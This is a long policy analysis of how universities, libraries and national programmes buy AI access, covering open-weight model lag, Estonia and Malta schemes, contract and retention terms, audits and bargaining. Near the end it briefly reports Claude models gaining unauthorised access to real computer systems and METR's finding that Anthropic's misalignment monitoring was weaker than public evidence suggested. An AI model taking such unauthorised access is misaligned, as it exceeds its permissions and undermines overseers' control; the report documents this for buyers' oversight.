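*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag by finding the first publicly sold closed model that scored at least as well on a combined set of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

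The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when the model came out on 4 November. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months for the first part of 2026, so the lag is not steadily disappearing. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* had extrapolated an earlier trend to a gap of zero on the day that Raschka measured a gap of 93 days.

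Open-weight models lag further in some skills. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity matched the closed models of six to seven months before. Epoch AI found a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't prepare their models for questions they have never seen, so the private tests may be the better guide to a university's own unusual problems.

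None of this matters much for most coursework. Last September's best model would have done well at criticising a student's essay plan or explaining a statistical test. Mozilla found that open and closed models could both handle software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, while closed models were about four months ahead on longer ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) expects open-weight models to gain ground in repetitive automated work, which is much of what a university's admissions or finance office might want from AI.

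The lag matters for long research projects, especially if a rival group has a better model. It also matters for the people who protect a university's network, because an attacker may be using the best current model against defences built with an older one.

The choice of model may be political as well as technical. Most IT departments represented at Taylor and Goldenberg-Hart's roundtables banned DeepSeek, a Chinese model, although one university allowed it inside its own controlled system. Running Kimi on a cooperative's servers would not send any data to China. But a university that refused to use Chinese models, or whose funders refused, would have to use Ergo and accept a lag of six months instead of three. A small college hosting a model on a single consumer graphics chip would be further behind. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models that run on one such chip took up to a year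 to match the frontier.

A cooperative could use more than one kind of model. It could answer 95% of its 200 million questions with its own models and send the hardest 5% to Fable through the gateway, at a list price of $560,000 a year. Having its own models would also help it negotiate a lower price. It would still need a contract with at least one frontier company, and if that contract ended, its most demanding users would be affected first.

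## AI access through public libraries and national programmes

Most people do not study or work at a university, so a contract like California State's does not cover them. Some public libraries now offer AI on computers in their branches, and a few national governments give students or residents a paid AI account. The library services cost little or nothing to use, but neither of the two best-documented ones promises a frontier model. Estonia and Malta have bought better-known products for far more people, and Malta refuses to publish what it pays.

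### A bundle of tools for $1,000 a kiosk

The Public AI Libraries Project is a nonprofit run by four technologists and three librarians. In a 2025–26 pilot with partners including the New Jersey State Library, it offered libraries a set of AI tools for $1,000 a year per kiosk, a workstation set aside for AI. The project compares this to a database subscription, since the library pays a single fee and its patrons share the access. Patrons take turns at the kiosk in time-limited sessions.

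The Public AI Libraries Project lists seven tools: Replit for writing and running software, Midjourney for images, Suno for music, Runway for video, Gamma for presentations, Edison for scientific research, and the project's own chat assistant. The list doesn't include ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the project does not name the model behind its assistant. Replit or Gamma may use a frontier model in the background, but patrons can't choose it or count on it. Patrons therefore get many kinds of tool but no assurance of a top model for what people most often want from AI, such as help with a letter or a contract.

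A kiosk in a library that opens 50 hours a week for 50 weeks a year offers 2,500 one-hour sessions, at 40 cents each if it is always in use. That is a good price, but in a city with 50,000 cardholders, one kiosk could give each of them only an hour every 20 years. Giving them each an hour a month would take 240 kiosks and cost $240,000 a year.

The same $1,000 would buy about 18,000 short questions to Claude Fable 5.2 at list price, or seven for every hour the kiosk is open. A library that mainly wants good text chat might therefore do better to pay for a frontier model by the token, with a spending limit. But it would lose the image, music and video tools, which are much of the bundle's appeal to teenagers and small businesses.

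The project does not appear to have published an evaluation of the pilot or any usage figures. Without them, a library can't tell how heavily its kiosk would be used, which would affect the cost per session far more than any discount.

### A county library runs its own models

By contrast, Weber County's library system in Utah put AI on its own machines. It began rolling out its text assistant, BrAIny, to the county's five branches in June 2026. *Weber County Library System rolls out BrAIny AI program at all branches* (Nielsen, 2026) reports on a presentation by Bryant Reeder, the system's IT manager. Patrons use BrAIny for free, and staff show them how to tell it what role to play and what to avoid. In one sample prompt, the user asks it to help a tenth-grader think through questions about a short story without giving the answers.

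| | Public AI Libraries Project | BrAIny |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Chat, coding, images, music, video, presentations, science | Text chat |
| Chat model | Not named | Open-weight models, not named |
| Cost to the library | $1,000 per kiosk a year | Not published |
| Limits | Shared sessions with a time limit | No internet access, but no cap on use |

Reeder says that conversations never leave the library's network and that staff cannot read them. He also points out that BrAIny can be wrong and cannot look anything up. The library recommends using it to prepare for meetings with a lawyer or a benefits office, but users may need this year's rules, which may not be in the models' training data. The library could reduce this problem by loading current local guides into the system.

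It's hard to judge BrAIny's quality because its models are unnamed. The best open-weight models are only about three months behind the frontier, but they need expensive servers, and a county library may well be running something smaller. Reeder himself calls ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini more powerful, and presents BrAIny as a place to learn skills that people can later use with those tools.

BrAIny's cost is also unknown, but the kiosk price provides a comparison. Weber's patrons logged 161,000 one-hour sessions on library computers last year. If a tenth of those sessions moved to Public AI kiosks, seven kiosks could handle them for $7,000 a year. BrAIny's hardware and the staff time to maintain it may cost more than that. If so, the county is paying extra for privacy and unlimited use.

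Other libraries concentrate on teaching. Route Fifty's *How libraries can help the public engage with AI* describes classes in Frisco, Texas, where patrons learn to build simple chatbots, and a new AI learning centre in San José's main library. OpenAI supplies some of the centre's free tools.

### Estonia buys for its schools

Estonia's AI Leap programme gives AI accounts to upper secondary students and their teachers. According to Eurydice's *Estonia* (2025), the government planned to begin with 20,000 students and 3,000 teachers on 1 September 2025 and was negotiating with OpenAI and Anthropic. It ended up using OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Teachers got premium versions of both in August 2025, but students had to wait until late January 2026 because schools had no legal basis for using AI in lessons until parliament changed the law in December.

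Apolitical's *AI Leap* explains that the students use an app that OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built on top of ChatGPT. If a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. It answers in Estonian except in language lessons. Educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as prompting students to catch their own mistakes, and the programme keeps testing the app against them. OpenAI is not allowed to train its models on the students' conversations.

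Estonia's pilot year had a budget of €4 million, half from the education ministry and half from private donors. That is about €160 for each of the roughly 20,000 students and 4,900 teachers, many times California State University's $24 per person. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Estonia's budget also covers teacher training and research. Still, California State's students got their accounts with hardly any guidance, and the difference in spending suggests that buying seats is only a small part of the work.

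Ülemiste City, a business district whose owner gave €3,700, says that the state will keep paying its half only while private donors pay theirs. This spares taxpayers some of the cost, but students could lose the app if companies have a bad year. Slides by the programme's director, Visak (2026), list over €1 million in private support from more than 30 donors. The donors' half of the budget would be €2 million, so the programme may have spent less than planned, or the two figures may cover different periods.

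Of the 156 schools, 154 took part, but use was much lower. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated their accounts, and just under half of those used the app each week, which was less than a fifth of everyone eligible. In May, the education minister said about half of the students were using it, according to Fintech Baltic. Take-up among teachers was higher, at 71% by March.

Early users in a test with 900 students liked being asked questions, but in a later survey, 182 respondents rated the student app 3.07 out of 5, according to *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report OpenAI published in November. The sample is small, and an app that withholds answers will probably annoy some students even if it teaches them more. Teachers who answered a separate question estimated that AI saved them 1.8 hours a week on average.

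It is not yet known whether students learn more. The University of Tartu, Stanford University and OpenAI are running a randomised trial with more than 9,000 students, and results are due by the end of 2026. In its own report, OpenAI warns that activations, use and satisfaction are not evidence of learning, and advises governments to require independent evaluation that a supplier cannot refuse. Estonia has followed this advice only partly, since OpenAI is helping to run the trial. The Estonian Language Institute has begun a more independent check, testing how well AI models handle the country's language and culture. AI companies could easily neglect Estonian, which has only about a million speakers.

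AI Leap also commissioned a risk assessment from the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics. The centre identified 12 risks, including a price increase that strains the state budget, a failure of the supplier's service, and an app that spreads values at odds with Estonia's own. It also warned that an app built in Estonia might be worse and less secure than one based on a foreign cloud service. Having both ChatGPT and Gemini in schools should help with the risks of price increases and service failures.

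This autumn the programme expanded to vocational and basic schools. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that basic schools will get teacher training but that their pupils can't use the app yet, which some critics find too cautious. The programme's director concedes that these pupils already use AI on a massive scale.

Estonia's fee is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but the programme is useful advertising. OpenAI's *The next phase of Education for Countries* lists Estonia, Greece, Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, Trinidad and Tobago, the United Arab Emirates and Italy's university rectors in the first group of national education partners, and Singapore as a later addition. An early customer with good researchers may be able to get a custom app that later customers can't.

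### Malta offers accounts to everyone

Malta extended access beyond schools. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that all Maltese citizens could have a year of ChatGPT Plus, its $20-a-month plan, if they first took a course on using AI. Thian, in *Malta first in the world to roll out free premium AI access*, reports that anyone aged 14 or over can sign in with a national digital identity and take the free online course, which lasts about two hours and is offered in Maltese or English. They then receive an email offering either ChatGPT Plus or a Microsoft 365 subscription that includes Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

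Within seven weeks more than 29,000 people had started the course and 15,839 had finished it, according to The Malta Independent's *More than 29,000 register for ‘AI għal Kulħadd’ programme* (2026). By early November about 50,000 had applied and 32,000 had finished. That is roughly 6% of the 574,000 residents whom Emerging Europe's *Sovereign by subscription* counts as eligible. (The true share is somewhat higher, because 574,000 appears to include children under 14.)

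A year of ChatGPT Plus for all 574,000 residents of Malta would cost about $138 million at the retail price, or $7.7 million for only the 32,000 who finished the course. At California State's price of $24 a person, covering every resident would cost $13.8 million, though for a more limited product.

Nobody outside the deal can say which of these figures is closest to what Malta pays. An opposition member of parliament asked for the agreement in October, and the economy minister refused to publish it because it contained commercially sensitive information. Illum's *Il-Gvern jirrifjuta li jippubblika l-ftehim ma’ OpenAI minħabba informazzjoni kummerċjalment sensittiva* reports that the minister offered to let the member read it in confidence.

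Malta's requirement that people take a two-hour course before getting a subscription is sensible, because those who finish it have shown some interest. More than half of California State's students and staff never activated the accounts it bought them. If Malta pays only for accounts it hands out, it also avoids paying for ones nobody claims. But the requirement will put off people who are busy, unwell or bad with computers, and they may be the ones who most need help with forms and letters. A library could teach them the course in person and let them use its computers.

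The subscription also lasts only a year, and OpenAI announced no terms for the second. Unless the government buys again, the first users will have to start paying in 2027, much as federal agencies did when their dollar offers ended. Malaysia has chosen to extend its scheme with another 100,000 free AI subscriptions for young people after a strong response to the first ones (Abd. Halim, 2026, *100,000 lagi langganan AI percuma untuk anak muda*).

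### Do AI companies owe the public free access?

Matthew Gaudet, a technology ethicist, argues in *A.I. should be free at public libraries* (2026) that AI companies should give American public libraries free licences for the full-featured versions of their tools, for use on library computers. His proposal, published in the Jesuit-run America Magazine, would leave the cost with the companies, whereas all these buyers assume that someone has to pay them.

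Gaudet's main argument for free access is that AI companies trained their models on a common inheritance that includes books, journalism, Wikipedia and the everyday writing of hundreds of millions of people, who did not consent and received nothing in return. Gaudet holds that a private company that extracts great value from something shared owes a debt to the community that produced it, so free access would be compensation rather than charity.

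A second reason is fairness between people who have AI and people who have it used on them. Health insurers write claim denials with AI while patients appeal by hand, and debt collectors use it against borrowers who mostly can't afford it. Gaudet thinks the AI companies made this imbalance worse and should help correct it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to benefit all of humanity, so Gaudet sees free library licences as a test of whether they meant it.

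The compensation argument does not easily explain why the debt should be owed to libraries. Many of the people who wrote the training text live outside the United States, and many library patrons wrote none of it. Authors can also receive money directly. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a title, to settle a copyright case. Veltman (2026), in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling*, found that some authors thought this too little. That case concerned pirated copies of books, and the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal. So the debt Gaudet describes is a moral one that a court would probably not enforce.

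But direct payment works only for people whose contribution someone can identify. No settlement will ever pay everyone who corrected a Wikipedia article or answered a question on a forum. A benefit open to the whole public is a reasonable way to compensate them, and libraries are a practical place to provide it. The argument would equally support free access in Estonian or Maltese libraries.

Gaudet calls the proposal inexpensive, which seems right for library computers, though access from home would cost far more. The United States has roughly 17,000 public library buildings. (Gaudet's figure of 123,000 includes other kinds of libraries, such as those in schools.) If patrons at each building used one computer to ask Fable ten short questions an hour for 2,500 hours a year, and to run one long task a day on 300 days, the questions would cost $24 million and the long tasks $34 million at list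 prices. The total of $58 million is less than 4% of Anthropic's settlement, and the companies' own costs would presumably be lower.

### Don't people already have free AI?

Anyone with a phone can use a free version of ChatGPT or Gemini, but Gaudet says these versions have low limits, run on older models and leave out document analysis and extended reasoning. Reeder agrees that it's "really hard to do something meaningful" on them. These restrictions weaken the case that the companies have already met much of their obligation by offering free access.

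California State's experience suggests that this is exaggerated, since most of its students who used ChatGPT stayed on the free version, although some didn't know they had a paid one. A free version is often enough for explaining a homework problem or improving a job application. It works less well for someone who needs to get through 200 pages of immigration papers in one evening and reaches the usage limit after the first ten.

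The objection also weakens Gaudet's first reason, that the companies owe compensation, more than the second, that insurers have better AI than patients. Every free answer counts towards any compensation owed, but a free version that improves every year doesn't close the gap between patients and insurers if the insurers' version improves just as fast. This is a reason for libraries to offer people with a dispute or a deadline a few sessions with the best model available, even if most patrons never need one.

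### What else the money could buy

Library budgets are the other difficulty. For the price of one kiosk, a Rhode Island library could buy about 14 e-book licences and shorten some of its waiting lists. The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* tells libraries to identify a clear public purpose before adopting AI and to consider alternatives to it.

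Gaudet would avoid this problem by having the companies supply the licence for free, but staff time still costs money. Someone has to teach patrons to check an answer and stop them from pasting a bank statement where they shouldn't. A free licence also leaves the library with no payment to withhold if the company later weakens the model or ends the offer. Libraries that accept one should at least get a fixed term and a promise of notice in writing.

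On present evidence, a library with little money should spend it on teaching first. Free tools are good enough for a class, and what patrons learn will still be useful after the tools change. The New Jersey State Library is working with the state libraries of Montana and Hawaii to develop AI training that other libraries can reuse, under a federal grant described in IMLS's *New Jersey State Library*. If patrons then run into the limits of free versions, the library would have a good reason to buy a paid one and some idea of how many sessions it needs.

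## Privacy, audit and secrecy clauses in library and AI contracts

Over about thirty years, libraries have persuaded many publishers to accept written duties to protect readers' privacy, provide access for disabled people and supply usage reports. OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard contracts already address some of these subjects, and both companies promise not to train models on institutions' conversations by default. Customers have much weaker rights to check what else happens to those conversations.

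### Terms that libraries wrote themselves

A model licence is a contract template that libraries write and send to a seller, so that negotiations start from the libraries' wording. The best-known American one, LIBLICENSE, grew out of a project at Yale University in the 1990s. Its 2014 version requires both sides to keep usage data confidential and lets the publisher share it with third parties only in aggregate. It also calls for publishers to support assistive software such as screen readers and to supply usage statistics in a standard format.

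A template has no force until a publisher signs it, and publishers often strike clauses. Most American states make library records confidential by law, which gives readers some protection even without a template. But legislators wrote those laws for borrowing records, and it is unclear how far the laws cover a conversation on an AI company's servers.

Libraries made slower progress against secret prices. The Association of Research Libraries urged its members in 2009 to stop signing contracts with non-disclosure clauses, but many still had such contracts in 2012.

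### How a COUNTER audit works

COUNTER is a nonprofit that sets the rules for counting how often people use electronic journals, e-books and databases. Libraries divide a subscription's price by its downloads when they decide what to cancel, so they need every publisher to count the same way.

COUNTER's *9 Audit* (2026) requires publishers that claim to follow the rules to pass an independent audit every year. A qualified accountant or an auditor approved by COUNTER carries it out online. COUNTER's *9.1 The Audit Process*, written for a slightly earlier release of the rules, sets out five stages:

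1. The publisher runs its reports through COUNTER's validation software and fixes any errors.
2. The publisher and the auditor agree on which reports to test.
3. For a full calendar month, the auditor uses test accounts on the publisher's website and records every search and download.
4. The auditor compares this record with the publisher's reports. If they differ too much, the publisher has three months to fix the problem.
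5. Once the publisher passes, COUNTER updates its registry of compliant platforms.

COUNTER's *E.1 Audit Requirements* allows a publisher to report up to 8% less use than the auditor recorded, or up to 3% more. If the auditor opens 1,000 articles, the report must show between 920 and 1,030. The tighter limit on overcounting makes sense, because inflated figures make a subscription look like better value.

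The audit covers only the test accounts, and the auditor doesn't have to give an opinion on any real customer's figures. The publisher supplies the test accounts, so it knows which ones the auditor is using. A publisher could pass and still miscount usage at a university with an unusual login system. The audit also doesn't cover what the publisher does with readers' identities, or whether anyone found the articles useful. But it's cheap for libraries, because one audit serves every customer that uses the reports.

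### What library consortia asked for in 2024

The International Coalition of Library Consortia, or ICOLC, is an association of about 200 consortia. When publishers began adding rules about AI to their licences, ICOLC (2024) published six principles for those clauses:

- Readers may use AI for any legal purpose that supports non-commercial research, teaching, learning and fair access to information.
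- Multi-year licences include set opportunities to revise the AI clauses.
- Publishers don't impose restrictions that nobody could enforce.
- The clauses don't stop authorised readers from making material fully accessible to other authorised readers.
- Publishers don't introduce the clauses in a way that cuts short a consortium's normal review.
- The clauses don't create new liability, especially for what readers do.

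The statement's endorsers include Jisc, Germany's DEAL consortium and LIBER, an association of European research libraries. LIBER (2025) endorsed it because some of the new restrictions seemed to contradict European law.

The statement covers using AI on journals and books but has no principles for buying AI. A university's contracts with publishers and AI companies can still conflict. If a student pastes a paywalled article into ChatGPT and the publisher's licence forbids this, the university may have broken its contract with the publisher. Under the general agreement that OpenAI used in 2025, the university also promised that it had the rights to everything its users entered, and agreed to cover OpenAI's costs if somebody sued over it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* similarly require the customer to defend Anthropic against claims about users' inputs. A consortium that negotiates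 both contracts is well placed to notice the conflict and get at least one seller to change its terms.

### What the AI companies promise universities

The table compares published terms for ChatGPT Edu and Claude for Education. The three OpenAI entries marked 2025 come from the general agreement mentioned above. OpenAI introduced a new version in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' terms. The other OpenAI entries come from a privacy page (OpenAI, 2026), *Service terms* (OpenAI, 2026) and data processing terms that took effect in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). The Claude entries come from Anthropic's *Who owns and manages the data of my Claude for Education account?*, its *Covered Models* and its standard commercial terms, which a university's own agreement may replace.

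| Subject | ChatGPT Edu | Claude for Education |
|---|---|---|
| Training on conversations | Not by default | Forbidden, unless the customer opts in |
| Retention | The university decides | At least 30 days by default for Fable 5.2 |
| Review by the company | May use content to enforce policies and prevent abuse (2025) | Automated safety review by default |
| Administrators' access | May be able to read, share and remove conversations | Off by default, but the university can ask for exports that include conversations |
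| Changes to the service or terms | Notice if an update materially reduces what the service does, then five working days to decide whether to leave (2025) | 30 days' notice of new standard terms or list prices |
| Limit on liability | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions (2025) | Fees paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions |
| Leaving | Returns or deletes personal data as instructed | Destroys customer content on request; exports need Anthropic's help |

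Google sells Gemini to universities as part of Workspace for Education, its package of email and office software. In 2025 it promised not to train models on these customers' conversations or let people review them without permission. Administrators could search and export conversations through Vault, Google's record-keeping tool. All three companies therefore give universities some way to read what their students write, although Anthropic's default makes this harder.

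OpenAI's service terms, last updated on 13 November 2026, override a customer's own agreement if the two conflict. A consortium could therefore negotiate a good clause and lose it when OpenAI changes its online terms. OpenAI has accepted a better rule in a version of its terms published by Carahsoft, the government reseller, which bars it from applying material policy changes to a customer that hasn't agreed to them.

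Anthropic's standard terms also let it suspend the service if supplying the customer would become materially more expensive. A consortium that negotiates a fixed price should have this clause removed, because it could otherwise lose the service just when that price was worth most.

If California State University's contract has the standard liability limit, OpenAI would normally owe at most a year's fees, or about $24 a person, for a leak of everyone's conversations. At the University of California, the figure would be about $2. Because the limit is based on fees, a lower price also lowers the supplier's maximum liability, which a consortium with a very cheap contract should take into account.

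These contracts fit public libraries especially badly. OpenAI's 2025 agreement allowed only one person per account, which rules out a shared login on a library computer. Both companies also restrict resale, so a consortium that buys access centrally and charges its members should get written permission to do so. A student-data agreement that OpenAI (2025) signed in December requires the customer to keep minors off the service unless a parent or guardian consents, and a library can't easily check that at a kiosk.

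A library can avoid shared accounts by paying for tokens and offering its own chat page that connects to the model. OpenAI's 2025 agreement expressly let customers build applications for their own users.

### Why a promise not to train isn't enough

Suppose a woman uses a library's AI service to ask how to leave a violent husband. The supplier never trains a model on her question, but it may keep a copy for weeks. A safety system may flag the conversation, an administrator may open it, hackers may steal it, or a court may order the supplier to produce it.

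As of November 2025, Anthropic kept conversations that its systems had flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven years. If users sent feedback on an answer, it kept the related data for five years.

Courts can also override a company's promise to delete user data. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted the conversations as possible evidence that ChatGPT reproduced their articles.

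The order to preserve conversations covered free ChatGPT, the individual paid plans, the Team plan for small organisations, and most customers who paid by the token. It did not cover ChatGPT Edu, ChatGPT Enterprise, or token customers with a zero data retention agreement, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of questions or answers after processing them. OpenAI's duty to preserve new conversations ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already set aside. The court later ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed, and a second judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

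A California State student who stayed on free ChatGPT that summer therefore had less privacy than one who used the university's account. This is a good argument for institutional purchasing. It is stronger than the promise not to train on users' data, because users of free ChatGPT can opt out of training on their own. But the exemption for ChatGPT Edu was based on what the court needed for this case. Another lawsuit could reach university accounts, and the companies' promises to delete data have exceptions for legal duties.

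In its data processing terms, OpenAI promises to tell customers about law enforcement demands where the law allows it. The promise doesn't mention demands from civil lawsuits, such as the one the publishers made.

### How large customers changed Anthropic's retention rule

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping all questions and answers for 30 days, even for customers it had promised zero retention. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* state that the rule for its most capable models overrides such promises. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the rule on every platform that sells these models, so a university couldn't avoid it by buying through Amazon or Google.

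Anthropic required data retention because a skilled attacker can split a cyberattack into many harmless-looking requests across several accounts, and a system that deletes each request at once can't connect them. But banks, hospitals and law firms found the requirement hard to reconcile with their own duties of confidentiality. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of the models.

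OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented a system designed to detect misuse across many requests while keeping its promise of zero retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's policy. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced its own alternative, developed with more than 100 customers.

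Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a customer can store the monitored data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software checks the data for signs of serious misuse and sends warnings to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, though the cloud company charges for storage. Every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system and a quarter of the country's hundred largest companies took part in discussions about the arrangement. No library consortium has customers of that size, but consortia may be able to use the same arrangement.

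The rollout was due to start in autumn 2026. Until it reaches eligible customers, they can get zero retention for their "own internal business applications", which may not include a chat service for library patrons. OpenAI's promise likewise applies to eligible customers who pay by the token, so it doesn't cover ChatGPT Edu seats. OpenAI also reserves the right to exclude particular models.

Anthropic's solution also creates a problem for libraries that a bank, which already monitors its employees, wouldn't have. A library that stored patrons' conversations and received warnings about them would be watching its readers, and the police could demand the records from the library itself. The American Library Association recommends that patron data stay under library or community control, but that is sensible only if the library also limits its own staff's access. A consortium could appoint a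 small outside panel to handle serious warnings and delete everything else after 30 days.

### Four things a buyer might want to audit

Data handling is the most familiar subject for an audit. An auditor would need to see the company's deletion records, a log of which employees opened conversations, and its contracts with the outside firms that process data. OpenAI has passed a SOC 2 audit, a standard examination of a company's controls for security and confidentiality. Such an audit can show that a deletion procedure exists and worked when tested, but not that a particular patron's conversation has been deleted.

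OpenAI's data processing terms let customers do their own audits only as far as data protection law requires, at most once a year and at their own expense. The results are confidential. European universities have a legal right to such audits, but many American libraries probably don't. A consortium could realistically ask for one independent audit a year on behalf of all its members. If the audit cost $150,000, a hundred members would pay $1,500 each.

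Usage and billing are the easiest to check because an auditor can use COUNTER's method, sending a known set of questions from test accounts and comparing the bill with the auditor's own record. At Claude Fable 5.2's list price, 1,000 short questions at 5.6 cents each should cost $56. With COUNTER's tolerances, any bill from $51.52 to $57.68 would pass. A model gateway makes this simpler because it keeps a separate count. However, some models produce hidden reasoning tokens before they answer, and the customer pays for these without being able to recount them.

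OpenAI's 2025 agreement based charges on usage "calculated by OpenAI" and gave customers 30 days to dispute an invoice. An annual audit would find most errors after that deadline. Buyers who pay per seat need different figures, such as how many people used the service each month and how many hit its limits.

Checking which model answered is harder. A supplier can save money by sending some questions to a smaller model, or by running a compressed version of the model the customer paid for. The label on an answer shows only which model the supplier says it used. For open-weight models, an auditor can run the original files and compare the answers statistically. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models this way and found that 11 gave measurably different answers from the originals. These differences don't prove dishonesty,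 since a company may compress a model to make it faster, but customers would want to know about them.

Nobody outside the company has a closed model's original files. The auditor could instead buy the same model under another name, paying by the token, then ask both services the same questions many times and look for consistent differences. A consortium could afford this but would need written permission, because both companies ban reverse engineering and might object to the test on that ground.

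Model behaviour covers the widest range of questions, including whether a model invents references, treats political topics fairly or gives a pupil the answer instead of a hint. A consortium can test much of this with its own questions. Running two thousand short questions would cost about $112 at Fable's list price, though having librarians and teachers mark the answers would cost far more. The consortium should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model, and keep the questions private so that developers can't prepare for them.

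It can't realistically test for rare and dangerous behaviour. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. Testing with a few thousand questions about homework and benefit forms would not have revealed that risk.

### What METR could see at Anthropic

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has had much better access to Anthropic than any library will get. In October 2026 it published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing unintended goals. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and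 was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR had access to examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR see internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. As a result, readers can't check part of the conclusion for themselves and have to trust METR.

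A consortium that demanded similar access would probably be refused, and would lack the staff to use it. It can instead ask a supplier for every outside safety review the supplier is free to share, and ask which parts are missing. It should not tell patrons that it has checked whether the model is safe.

### Minimum clauses for a consortium

The American Library Association concedes that libraries can't hold AI suppliers accountable on their own. A consortium could start with the following clauses, several of which resemble the federal government's draft AI clause.

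1. The signed contract overrides the supplier's online terms, and later changes to those terms bind members only if the consortium agrees. Suppliers will object that they must be able to change safety rules quickly for everyone. The consortium could accept urgent safety changes if members may then leave with a refund. OpenAI already refunds prepaid fees to customers who leave because they object to a new data processor.

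2. The supplier deletes conversations within 30 days unless a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them, and reports each year how many it kept longer. It may fear that attackers could use the figures to work out how closely it monitors them, but one total for the whole consortium would tell them very little.

3. The supplier warns the consortium before it gives conversations to anyone else, including the parties to a civil lawsuit, unless the law forbids a warning. Court deadlines can be short, so the supplier will want to promise only reasonable efforts. That is acceptable if it has to contact just one person at the consortium.

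4. If conversations leak through the supplier's fault, it pays up to a fixed sum per affected user, however low the contract price. This will be hard to get. A company that charges $2 a person has good reason to refuse a potential bill of $100 a person, and the consortium may have to pay more or buy insurance.

5. The supplier provides monthly figures for active users, questions and costs, broken down by model. It accepts one independent audit a year and lets members dispute a bill for 12 months. Suppliers will call the figures commercially sensitive and the audit disruptive. Publishers have managed with similar reports and audits for years.

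6. Every answer records which version of which model produced it, and members get 30 days' notice before the supplier replaces a model. AI companies often update their products to fix security problems, so the clause should allow emergency changes with an explanation afterwards.

7. Members may test the service and publish the results. The supplier's best objection is that a published test could teach people how to get around its safeguards. Members could agree to report such weaknesses privately and wait 90 days before publishing them.

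8. Anyone may read the price and the contract. The supplier will worry that other customers will demand the same price, and may offer a smaller discount. After libraries' experience with secret journal prices, that cost is usually worth accepting. OpenAI's 2025 agreement went the other way and barred both sides from making any public statement about it without permission.

9. For 90 days after the contract ends, users can download their conversations, their files and the instructions for any assistants they built, in formats that other software can read. Suppliers will point out that some assistants depend on features that no competitor has. The clause needs to cover only what users wrote or uploaded themselves.

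If a supplier rejects most of the list, the consortium should hold out longest for the first clause. Without it, the supplier could agree to the other eight and later weaken them by changing its online terms.

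## Publishers and AI companies as bargaining opponents

Whether an AI company accepts a consortium's terms depends largely on what each side could do without a deal. Libraries know from experience how publishers bargain, but AI companies are in a different position.

| | Journal publisher | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | None for a particular article, apart from free copies and loans | Rival frontier models, and open-weight models a few months behind |
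| Cost of serving one more user | Close to nothing | Rises with use |
| Sales to individuals | Few, mostly single articles at high prices | Monthly plans, with free versions to attract customers |
| Dependence on institutional buyers | Heavy on libraries as a whole, light on any one consortium | Light on libraries and universities, since businesses and individuals buy too |
| Speed of product change | Slow | New models every few months |
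| Switching costs | Loss of new issues, and sometimes of old ones | Rebuilding assistants, moving data and learning a new tool |

The first row favours the AI buyer, and the third and fourth favour the AI company. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* suggests that a company will struggle to keep a market advantage with a fixed level of capability, because cheap models catch up so quickly. The company therefore has to keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integrations with other software. Such integrations are useful to a university, but they also make it harder to switch to another supplier.

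### A formula for the price

A simple model of bargaining assumes that two parties share whatever they gain by agreeing. Inderst, in *The Economics of Buyer Power*, a talk on competition policy, calls this gain the "net surplus". It is the total value of the deal minus what each side could get without it. Five quantities turn this idea into a price:

- V is what the service is worth to the buyer.
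- c is what it costs the seller to provide.
- A is the buyer's net outside option, meaning the value of its best alternative minus what that alternative costs.
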